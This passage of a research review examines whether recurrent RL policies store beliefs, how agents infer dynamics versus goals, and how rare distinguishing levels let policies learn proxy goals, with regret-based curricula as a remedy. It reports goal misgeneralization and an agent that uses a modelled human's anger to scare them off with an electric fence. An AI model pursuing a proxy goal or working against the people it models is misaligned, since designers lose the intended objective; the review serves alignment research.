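|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, early in training | −0.881 | 0.64 days | 68% |
| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.135 | 4.37 days | 75% |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.126 | 13.76 days | 79% |
| Automatic, long run | 0.305 | longer, at larger scale | 83% |

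Akkaya and colleagues expected this pattern. But the first three rows are snapshots of a single training run, so the policies with broader randomization had also trained longer. Longer training on a narrow range of environments might have raised the accuracy too. Separating the two effects would require comparing policies trained for the same amount of time on ranges of different widths.

### Whether memory keeps only what the task needs

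Akkaya and colleagues interpret the levelling-off at 2 bits as a sign that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act well. They explain the gap between size and mass the same way, since a cube's size affects how hard it is to turn a face more than its mass does. Their interpretation fits the selective learning expected of an ideal agent, but the levelling-off could also occur because the hand's experience doesn't reveal the size more precisely, or because the memory holds more than a small probe can extract.

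One comparison seems to support their view. The block-turning policy stored more about mass than the Rubik's cube policy did, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because it tosses the block, which requires judging the force. But tossing a block also reveals more about its mass than turning it slowly does, so the difference could instead come from better evidence.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested selectivity more directly. They trained recurrent networks in small environments where they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the memory and that belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

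In one environment, the agent learns from its first observation whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. For a corridor of length 50, the belief covers 102 equally common combinations of position and treasure location, so it contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Information and reward rose together during training. However, the treasure's location accounts for only one bit and the agent's position for the rest, so a high total doesn't by itself show that the agent remembers where to turn.

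The researchers then added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each one at every step. During training, the agent's memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze.

The same selectivity appears in a more complex task. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach given coordinates in 3D copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement. They reached the goal 95% of the time in new houses, while memoryless agents almost never did. When the researchers trained a network to recover an agent's earlier positions from its memory, the network was less accurate about detours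 than about the rest of the path.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can succeed even if the policy has learned nothing from its history. The robot hand's policy receives the positions of its fingertips, and a large cube holds the fingers farther apart than a small one. A probe for cube size might therefore rely only on the hand's current posture. Training a second probe on the current observation alone would test this, but Akkaya and colleagues don't report doing so.

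In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), a robot has to intercept a moving target that disappears from view. The researchers read the policy's memory after the target vanished but before the robot moved, so the robot's posture could not reveal the target's motion. On two measures of that motion, probes that read the memory had average errors of 0.0101 and 0.0087, compared with 0.0158 and 0.0194 for probes that read the last visible frame. The memory evidently held information that no single frame contained.

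An untrained network is another useful control. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from a blind agent's memory, and scored it by the overlap between the predicted and real free space. The average overlap was 32.5%. When they moved an agent with random weights along the same paths and decoded its memory, the overlap was 12.5%. So some of the floor plan can be recovered from any record of the path, but learning to navigate made much more of it recoverable. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera, and suggest that those agents could succeed with simpler strategies.

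A powerful enough probe can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how far away a goal is in a maze. It scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether its input was the goal's raw coordinates, a random scrambling of them or a learned representation. Any input that identifies the goal's position also determines the distance, and the probe can learn to calculate it.

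Training can also put information about the environment directly into a policy's memory. *SleepWalking* (2026) decodes the terrain's shape from the recurrent memory of a legged robot without cameras, but training had used privileged information to shape that memory. The timing of the estimate is therefore more informative than the probe's success. On stairs, the memory first forms an incomplete estimate after the feet make contact, then revises it as the robot settles into a climb.

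### When memory has the form of a belief

High mutual information doesn't show that a memory is organized as a belief. A complete recording of the history contains all the information in the belief, because applying Bayes' rule to the recording gives the belief. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter test, comparing recurrent networks with ideal Bayesian agents on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot machines, all with known optimal solutions.

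The networks behaved nearly optimally. To compare their internal computations with the ideal agent's, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a machine that moves from one memory state to another as it receives inputs. They gave the network and the ideal agent the same inputs, then trained one mapping from the network's states to the ideal agent's and another in the opposite direction. They checked how close each mapping's translated states were to the real ones, and whether the translated and real states produced the same outputs. Two machines that can simulate each other in this way perform equivalent computations.

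The mapping from network to ideal agent worked well, but the reverse mapping sometimes produced the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to networks that keep more than one memory state for the same belief. Two such states can easily be translated into one, but the reverse mapping can't turn one state back into two, and a compromise between them may not make the network behave correctly.

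The untrained networks show why both directions matter. On the slot-machine tasks, a random network's states could often be translated into the ideal agent's states about as closely as a trained network's could. A large random network tends to reach a different state for every history, and a flexible mapping can recover the belief from that state. After ten coin tosses there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible counts of heads, so such a network distinguishes far more histories than the belief requires.

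*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* applied the same test to a wider set of tasks, including some where the hidden state changes over time. In most tasks, agents trained only on reward again behaved almost optimally but did not form compact beliefs. When the researchers instead trained the memory to predict the next observation and reward, a narrow layer of the network came much closer to the ideal belief in both directions of the test. Memory is therefore more likely to resemble a belief when training rewards prediction, and good behaviour is weak evidence that it does.

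A belief must also reflect how likely each possibility is. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text governed by one of eight hidden states at a time. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer, and accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities. A probe on a control model's activations also identified the state more often than chance, but it matched the ideal observer's probabilities poorly. Scoring a probe only on whether it picks the right answer, as with the probe for above-average cube size, would miss this difference.

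### Whether the policy acts on what it stores

To show that a policy uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the policy acts differently. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the hand's whole memory, the next flip took longer, so the policy was using something in it, but not necessarily the cube's size. A more specific test would replace only the information about size and check whether the grip changed to suit the new value.

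Wijmans and colleagues had a blind agent find its way through a house, then gave its final memory to a second agent that started from the same place. They scored each agent on whether it succeeded and how close its path came to the shortest one. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%, and the second often took shortcuts through places the first had never visited. The memory accounts for only part of that gain, because second agents given an empty memory or one from an untrained network already scored about 72%. The remaining 13 points must come from what the first agent had stored. However, the second agent was trained to use such memories, so the experiment shows that the information is usable, not that the first agent used it. There is better evidence for that from tests that limited how far back the first agent's memory reached, in which its performance kept improving until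 the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed selected parts of an agent's memory. The agent learns random mazes over repeated attempts and typically takes about 250 steps to settle on a good path. When they started it with a memory taken from after it had settled, it took only about 50. They then identified the directions in memory most closely correlated with the agent's paths. The agent still took about 50 steps when they randomized everything except those directions, but about 250 when they randomized only those directions.

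This is strong evidence that the policy uses that part of its memory, but weaker evidence that the memory contains a belief about the maze. The researchers chose the directions for their relation to the agent's behaviour rather than to the position of the walls, so the memory could instead contain a route to repeat.

A change in memory can also change an action without improving the decision. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot policy called Mem-0, which keeps an explicit record of past observations. In one task, the robot picks up a block and later has to return it to the tray it came from. They built pairs of histories that began at different trays but ended in an identical situation. Swapping the memories changed the robot's movements in all 64 pairs. The robot chose the right tray 73% of the time, but it chose correctly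 with both memories on every repetition in only 20 pairs. In another task, swapping memories changed the movements in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose.

The memory did affect behaviour over a longer stretch. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the record during a run with one from an episode that had begun at a different tray, the robot went to that other tray in all 48 cases. A policy can evidently depend on its memory and still be unreliable at a particular decision. *Predictive Coding* describes a similar case with eleven slot machines, one of which paid little but revealed which of the others was best. Agents trained only on reward learned to play that machine first, but then failed to use what it revealed consistently.

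The experiment that comes closest to supporting all three claims at once involves prediction rather than action. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a transformer that predicts sequences generated by interacting agents. The paper identifies the part of the transformer's activations that encodes the belief about one agent and replaces it with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions shifted toward those that Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief.

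*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that editing a belief may also edit a stored copy of the next prediction, since the belief determines that prediction, and that this copy could account for the test's whole result. Its experiments therefore also shifted the belief in a direction that left the next prediction unchanged, and this still had a distinctive effect on the model's internal representations. For the gripper, the equivalent would be to change the odds in favour of a light cube from 3:1 to 20:1. The next grip should be gentle at either odds, but after one failure only the gripper with odds of 3:1 should switch to a firm grip.

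### What a probe for the goal would need

The same methods could in principle show what a policy has inferred about its goal, but only if the goal varies, because a probe is trained to distinguish activations that go with different values. In the red-door maze, every training environment has the same goal, so there is no variation to train a probe on. The policy must also have to infer the goal. The robot hand gets a new target orientation after each success, but it receives that target as an input, so finding it with a probe would show only that the network had kept its input.

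If each network has one fixed goal, researchers could try to identify it by comparing the weights of networks trained for different goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports trying this with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. No classifier it tested could tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The paper argues that too many different networks can realize the same goal. This is a serious objection to reading a fixed goal from the weights, but a weaker one to probing a single network whose goal changes between episodes, because the probe then compares states of the same network.

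The agent therefore has to infer a changing goal from what it observes. *Predictive Coding* includes a simple case, in which a cart must use noisy distance readings to work out which end of a track its goal is at. The agent trained to predict its observations and rewards formed a belief about the goal that closely matched the ideal one. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could recover changing subgoals from a network trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour, although the recordings didn't label them. Those subgoals belonged to whoever produced the recordings, so the probes don't show that the network has a goal of its own.

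The cart's physics never changes, so that experiment can't show whether a probe distinguishes the goal from the dynamics. Suppose a hidden wind also pushes the cart, and in 90% of training runs it blows toward the goal. A probe that detects only the wind will predict the goal with 90% accuracy. In held-out runs where the wind always blows away from the goal, that probe will always be wrong, while a probe that reads the goal will remain accurate. These runs need to be long enough for the distance readings to identify the goal, because early on even an ideal agent trained on such data would treat the wind as evidence about the goal.

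Probes for proxy goals need the same kind of test. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, the labels "door" and "red object" are identical, and a probe trained on them could be detecting either. Finding out which requires testing the probe on blue doors and on red objects that aren't doors. Even then, the probe might not identify the goal, because a network could represent the positions of both and pursue only one.

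*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a probe to decode a map, including the positions of the agent and the goal square, from a language model's activations as it moves through a grid. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, even for some moves that were mistakes in the real grid. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards.

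Showing which goal a policy pursues would again require an intervention. In the cart example, researchers could replace the part of memory that seems to hold the goal with the same part from a run with the opposite goal. The cart should then turn around but keep correcting for the wind in its own run. If it began correcting for the other run's wind, the replaced part would also have contained information about the dynamics.

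## Inferring how the world works and inferring what is wanted

An agent can't learn by exploring the red-door maze whether its designers wanted it to reach doors or red objects. An agent that is good at inferring how its environment works may therefore have had no practice at inferring its goal.

### Dynamics parameters and reward parameters

Grigsby and colleagues describe a task by two hidden parameters, (c_d, c_r), where c_d sets the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions, and c_r sets the reward function. In the framework of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, only the dynamics varied. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) extended that framework to rewards.

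An agent that sees the full state can update its belief about both parameters by Bayes' rule. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, give a general formula, which for this pair becomes

P(c_d, c_r | h_t) ∝ p(c_d, c_r) · p(s₀ | c_d, c_r) · Π_i T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c_d) · R(r_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, c_r).

The factors on the right are the prior, the probability of the starting layout, and the probabilities of each observed transition and each observed reward. The transition probabilities depend on c_d but not on c_r, so observing transitions can change the agent's belief about the goal only if the prior or the starting layout links c_d and c_r.

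As before, the agent's own choices carry no information about what is hidden, but the choices of someone who knows the goal do. A demonstrator is much more likely to walk past three red objects to reach a blue door under some reward functions than under others, so the demonstration adds a factor that depends on c_r. Instructions and corrections can also add such a factor.

Memory-based policies can learn to infer either parameter. Zintgraf and colleagues tested simulated robots that had to discover which direction or speed earned reward, and a walker whose physical parameters varied. Their method and RL² both adapted within the first trial. Such policies can evidently infer reward parameters, provided that training varies them and the agent receives evidence about them.

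### Two candidate goals

Suppose half of the training mazes reward the agent for reaching a door (goal A) and half for reaching something red (goal B), with no other difference between them. The agent starts with a belief of 50% in each goal. It takes a step and slides a certain distance, which on this floor happens with probability 0.2 whichever goal applies. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | slide) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

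The likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B, is 1. It is still 1 after a million such steps, so the agent may know the friction to many decimal places while its belief about the goal stays at 50%.

Then the agent touches a blue door and receives a reward. Say that a person presses the reward button and sometimes makes mistakes, so that a reward appears here 90% of the time under goal A and 10% of the time under goal B. Now

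P(A | reward) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

One signal has changed the agent's belief about its goal, which a million steps could not do, and a second would raise that belief to almost 99%. But a reward at a red door would not have changed the belief, because it is equally likely under both goals. To learn its goal, an agent needs a channel that depends on the goal and a situation in which the candidate goals would produce different signals.

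If physics and goals are correlated in the training set, an agent can learn to treat physics as evidence about the goal. Suppose 80% of the training mazes with slippery floors have goal A. On a slippery floor, an ideal agent will then assign goal A a probability of 0.8 before it has received any reward. If the designers of a new slippery maze intend goal B, the agent will need evidence against goal A to correct its belief. The table shows its belief in goal A after it touches blue doors and receives no reward, an outcome nine times as likely under goal B as under goal A.

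| Slippery training mazes with goal A | Belief from physics alone | After one contrary signal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 55% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### When every training environment has the same goal

If all the training environments share one goal, even an ideal Bayesian agent starts out certain of that goal, and no later evidence can make it less certain. Training never rewards a neural network for using evidence about the goal in this case, because a policy that ignores the evidence can do as well in every training environment as one that infers the goal from it. The goal that the policy pursues is fixed in its weights, and training has not taught it to use its memory to revise that goal.

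In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in supervised learning. In one example, a network must predict how far an object is rotated from a reference position. Each task supplies sample images that reveal the reference position for one object. If there are only a few training objects, the network can store their reference positions in its weights and ignore the samples. It then does well on new images of those objects but badly on new objects. Unlike this network, the memorizing coin network described earlier did use its samples, the tosses, to recognize a coin from its training.

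The usual remedy is to design the tasks so that no single fixed answer can solve them all, for example by shuffling the labels between tasks. Yin and colleagues instead propose penalizing information stored in the weights. They reason that storing the answers to many tasks takes more information than storing a rule for reading the answer from the samples. This probably doesn't hold for a single shared goal. Storing "go to the door" takes very little information, likely less than storing a procedure for finding out what somebody wants.

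Grigsby and colleagues saw the expected result in a simulated walker. After training on 10,000 bodies with one reward for walking forward, an ordinary meta-trained agent did not follow new reward signals for crouching or walking backward. Adding a few environments with a different goal may not be enough to prevent this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximize average reward can still leave a policy with a proxy goal if the situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true goal are rare enough.

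### Varying environments and rewards separately in ColorGrid

Most experiments on adaptation vary only the dynamics, only the reward, or both at once. Grigsby and colleagues built a test called ColorGrid in which they could control the two separately. The agent moves around a square grid in which each cell gives a different reward, set by a table c_r, and it should find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. It doesn't see its true position, because a hidden permutation c_d scrambles the cell labels. When the agent moves to the next cell, its observed position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid.

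The researchers trained agents on a 9-by-9 grid with different numbers of permutations, each combined with different numbers of payoff tables. They then gave each agent six trials in new combinations. A meta-trained RL² agent generalized better when it had trained on more permutations or more payoff tables, but closing the gap between its performance on training tasks and on new ones required a diverse mixture of both.

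Behaviour foundation models, which train without rewards, had the opposite weakness. They learn behaviours for many possible reward functions and, when used, select one by fitting the rewards they observe. In a single fixed environment these models adapted to new payoff tables, but they failed once training covered several permutations, because they could infer c_r but not c_d. When Grigsby and colleagues added a module that estimated the dynamics, the models could adapt again. This is good evidence that an agent can have either ability without the other, although ColorGrid is a toy problem and the agents learned from recordings of random movement, which put the meta-trained agent at a disadvantage.

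The set-up also shows why an agent can use a reward signal without inferring a goal from it. An agent trained with many permutations but only one payoff table could work out its true position from one reward reading, since nearly every cell gives a different reward. It could then walk to the best cell, whose true position never changes, without working out the permutation. Such an agent would depend heavily on its reward input, but only to locate itself. With a new payoff table, it would go to the wrong place.

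### Cheap environments and scarce rewards

Grigsby and colleagues argue that environments are rapidly becoming easier to generate. Simulators run on fast parallel hardware, language models help write their code, and other models can generate an interactive world from a prompt. Reward functions have not become easier to write in the same way. Someone has to anticipate what people will ask of the agent and express it as a number at every step, and an imperfect formula can fail once an agent optimizes it hard.

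One could object that reward functions are easy to produce at random. The payoffs in ColorGrid are random numbers, and *GREMLIN* (2026) generates rewards from untrained neural networks. One network picks a preferred action in each state, and the agent loses half a point for any other choice. Another network adds or subtracts up to half a point depending on the next state. To avoid trivial tasks, the generator discards a preferred strategy if it chooses the same action in more than 75% of sampled states.

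Random rewards could teach an agent that its goal varies and that it must look for evidence of what the goal is. They can't ensure that the training goals resemble the ones people will actually have, and an agent learns a prior over goals just as it learns a prior over physics. In one test, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to find hidden goals on a circle but never placed a goal in the upper-left quarter. The ordinary meta-trained agent did much worse on goals in that quarter than a hybrid that also learned behaviours without rewards. The hybrid kept improving for more than 20 trials, although it had trained with only three. But it failed on five new manipulation tasks with a robot arm, so relevant training goals are still needed.

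If developers respond to these costs by generating many more environments for the same few reward functions, their agents will get much more practice at inferring dynamics than at inferring goals.

### A hidden target

It isn't always obvious whether a hidden quantity belongs to the dynamics or the reward. A useful test is to imagine giving the agent a perfect simulator of its environment but no reward, instruction or example. The quantity belongs to the dynamics if the simulator would reveal it.

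In the grid search of Zintgraf and colleagues, the target's location is a reward parameter rather than part of the layout, because even a perfect simulator of movement would not reveal it. The agent loses 0.1 points in every cell except the target, where it gains 1, so it learns by elimination. If 20 cells are equally likely and it visits one without finding the target, the probability of each remaining cell rises from 1/20 to 1/19. The trained network did this, predicting no reward in the cells it had visited and exploring the others.

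If the target is a visible door, its position is part of the layout, and the agent can find it by looking. The reward parameter then specifies whether doors are the goal. A policy can become very good at finding doors in new mazes without having to infer whether they are the goal.

Sometimes designers build the environment so that its dynamics carry information about the goal. In the navigation task with hidden wind, a trial lasts 75 steps unless the agent reaches the goal sooner, and the agent receives a flag when a new trial begins. The agent can therefore infer from an early flag that it has just reached the goal, even if it never sees a reward.

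### A rule that changes which object pays

AdA's hidden rules are part of the dynamics. They change which objects are useful from task to task, but when the goal is to hold a black cube, an agent could use a perfect simulator to find out which objects produce one.

*Emergent Models* (2026) describes a small simulated world that switches between phases in which the agent must chase resources and phases in which it must avoid them. To find out which phase it is in, the agent has to taste a resource and observe the reward. It then has to remember the result, because the reward stays in its input for at most six steps, while a phase lasts about 300 on average. The phase can change without warning, so the agent also has to taste again from time to time. It could not identify the phase through any amount of practice at steering, so the phase is a reward parameter.

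However, a small change in the description can move a quantity from the dynamics to the reward, or the reverse. Suppose an agent earns reward for keeping its energy high, and only one of two fruits contains energy. If the agent can see its energy level, it can find the nourishing fruit by eating both and watching the level, even without a reward signal. Which fruit contains energy is then a fact about the dynamics, and the goal of having energy is the same in every environment. If the agent sees only the reward, the same fact becomes a reward parameter.

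By the same reasoning, one could describe any agent that adapts to changing rewards as having a single unchanging goal, to obtain reward. For such an agent, the value of each object is just information about how to reach that goal. The agent would appear to infer its designers' wishes as long as the reward matches what they want.

### A co-player with aims of its own

People are part of an agent's environment, and what they want affects what happens next, so an agent may learn their preferences as part of the dynamics. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) gives a simple example in which an agent presses a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them away. The agent can scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduces its reward at every step, so the best strategy is to switch it on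 just before the human gets angry.

Wichers then trained a classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from the agent's activations whether the human was satisfied. It scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the image of the scene scored 0.80, and one that used the activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took its apples scored 0.79. The agent represented the human's satisfaction much more clearly when its own reward depended on it.

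This agent had learned something about what a person wanted, and it used that information to defend its apples against them. In the notation above, the person's preferences were part of c_d but not of the agent's reward. Wichers suggests connecting the two by extracting the classifier and using it as a new reward function, but did not test this.

### A layout that people have shaped

The starting layout can also be evidence of the goal if people have lived in it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. Its owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the same point with an untrodden carpet beside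 a paved path.

The robot has to understand the dynamics to interpret this evidence. Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase, and a collision always breaks it. If she doesn't care about vases, she picks a route at random and has a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing. If she does care, she always takes the other route. Finding the vase intact after one crossing therefore doubles the odds that she cares, and after ten crossings it multiplies them by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But if a collision breaks the vase only 10% of the time, the vase has a 95% chance of surviving one crossing even if Alice doesn't care. Finding it intact after one crossing then raises the robot's belief that she cares from 50% to just 51%.

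Knowing how the world works can thus help an agent judge how much a piece of evidence reveals about what someone wants. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows the dynamics, because otherwise it couldn't tell which features of the room people had caused. Their method also fails when Alice's behaviour is uninformative. In one test, the vase stood far from any route she would have taken but directly in the robot's way, and the robot broke it.

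Ordinary domain randomization removes this source of evidence. The simulator draws the layout at random, with no history of people acting on it, so the layout has no connection to anyone's preferences. An agent trained there has no reason to learn that an intact vase is evidence of what people want.

### The robot hand and AdA

Akkaya and colleagues train each of their robot hand's policies on only one task, so they define a policy's meta-learning as learning about the dynamics during a trial. The policy receives its targets, but not the reward, as inputs.

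The targets changed constantly during training, so the policy had to learn to follow them. When the real hand turned the wrong face by accident, the best policies could usually turn it back and then make the requested move. But the rest of the reward function never varied. The hand earned 5 points for each target it reached and lost 20 for dropping the cube, so one drop cancelled out four successes. An owner with a fragile object might want the hand to be far more careful. Even if the hand inferred that object's size and weight perfectly, none of its inputs would indicate how bad a drop would be.

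*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, an agent that receives an encoding of its goal. Its goals vary widely in training, so it has to learn what the encoding means. This is still easier than inferring a goal from evidence, which agents in XLand-MiniGrid must do. If AdA's designers had encoded the wrong goal, its ability to learn hidden rules would have helped it achieve that wrong goal.

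## What randomized training does to the goal a policy pursues

A policy trained for a single goal may store the intended goal or a proxy in its weights, and randomization favours the intended goal only if some environments penalize pursuing the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common those environments need to be.

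### Levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each generated environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. For example, the intended goal might be for a mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on this level can never penalize a policy for going to the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended one. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes the level distinguishing.

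Their first theorem is about training that maximizes average reward, as domain randomization does, but stops slightly short of the best possible average. If the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing is no larger than this tolerated shortfall, a policy that fully pursues the proxy still counts as near-optimal. Suppose total reward per level runs from 0 to 1 and 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 98% and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is within 0.02 of the best. Training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 can therefore stop at this policy. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing once the policy is in use, and it loses at least 0.8 on each of them, it will lose at least 0.72 on average.

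The theorem shows only that training can end this way. The outcome depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and finding that out requires experiments.

### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomization taught the intended goal |
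|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they competently went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. Varying the walls from level to level did not prevent this goal misgeneralization.

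These thresholds depend on details of the experiment. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input marked each once, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little, as the theorem would suggest, because it reduces the shortfall. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in Cheese on a Dish, agents trained past the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

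### Selecting levels by regret

Those alternatives select levels by regret, the highest reward any policy could earn on a level minus the reward the current policy earns there. The approach comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), and researchers have mostly used it to make agents' skills more general. One version, prioritized level replay, keeps a store of levels much as AdA's curriculum did, but ranks them by estimated regret. It repeatedly draws new levels from the training distribution, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the policy on those.

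A second version, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited copies with high regret.

This finds the rare cases because the policy has high regret on them. For example, a mouse might always go to the corner. Reward is discounted by 0.1% per step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse gets 0.98 and its regret is zero. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it, its regret is 0.98. Levels where it misses the cheese therefore stay in the store and the mouse trains on them repeatedly, even if they make up only a tiny part of the original distribution and nobody knows in advance what the proxy is.

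Selecting the levels with the lowest reward would not work, because the mouse also earns nothing when walls block every route to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, and in most cases about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since no policy could earn more reward there.

Their second theorem is that if training comes within a small margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, it cannot produce goal misgeneralization beyond that margin. The policy observes the whole level, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst regret is at most 0.02 therefore falls at most 0.02 short of the best possible average return on any mix of levels it is later given.

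In practice, the methods did better than domain randomization, but this guarantee did not fully hold. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them taught the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers supplied ACCEL with the exact value of each level's maximum reward, it was robust in all three environments, even with only 0.001% distinguishing levels. Some trained mice still failed at particular cheese positions.

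Selection can also fail when no training level separates the cheese from the corner, because replay then has no such level to select. ACCEL solved even this case, but only when its edits could move the cheese.

The other main failure came from estimating regret. Outside toy problems nobody knows the maximum reward, so a common substitute is the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In Keys and Chests, an agent is unlikely to do very well on a distinguishing level by chance, because the chests are rare. The substitute is then too low, and the level appears to have little regret. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used this estimate. Calculating the exact maximum required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is feasible only because the mazes are small.

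Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a similar weakness in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route and the agent must fetch a key. Replay with two common regret estimates did extremely poorly. Their new estimate worked much better. It compares the reward the agent received with the highest future reward its value network predicted at any point it reached.

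Mead and colleagues' way of scoring levels may help less with proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues found in one experiment that an agent's value network had learned a different proxy from its policy, so the network's estimates of what is promising can be wrong too. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. A mouse that always goes to the corner might never solve the levels it most needs to train on, and those levels would then score zero.

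*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an alternative to regret estimates for tasks with infrequent rewards, where those estimates track success poorly. It scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level that the mouse solves by accident 5% of the time scores 0.0475, while one it solves 99% of the time scores 0.0099. However, a level it never solves scores zero. This score also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes, and its effect on proxy goals was untested when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote.

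### Preferences that the reward leaves open

Each of these experiments tests one proxy the researchers already had in mind, but ordinary training is usually consistent with several goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. The reward in that example is equally consistent with a preference for red things, for crosses or for red crosses.

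Their main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on one object, and the rest on one object and then another. The researchers gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 test environments, including objects with colours and shapes that had never been goals. For each agent, they then used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, although the reward did not require this.

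Brown and Young report several regularities:

- **Some features matter more than others.** Agents usually generalized by shape more than by colour. The cross shape had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.
- **Early goals persist.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds.
- **Repeated features crowd out new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
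- **Order can matter.** Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably, but mainly when the two objects shared a feature.

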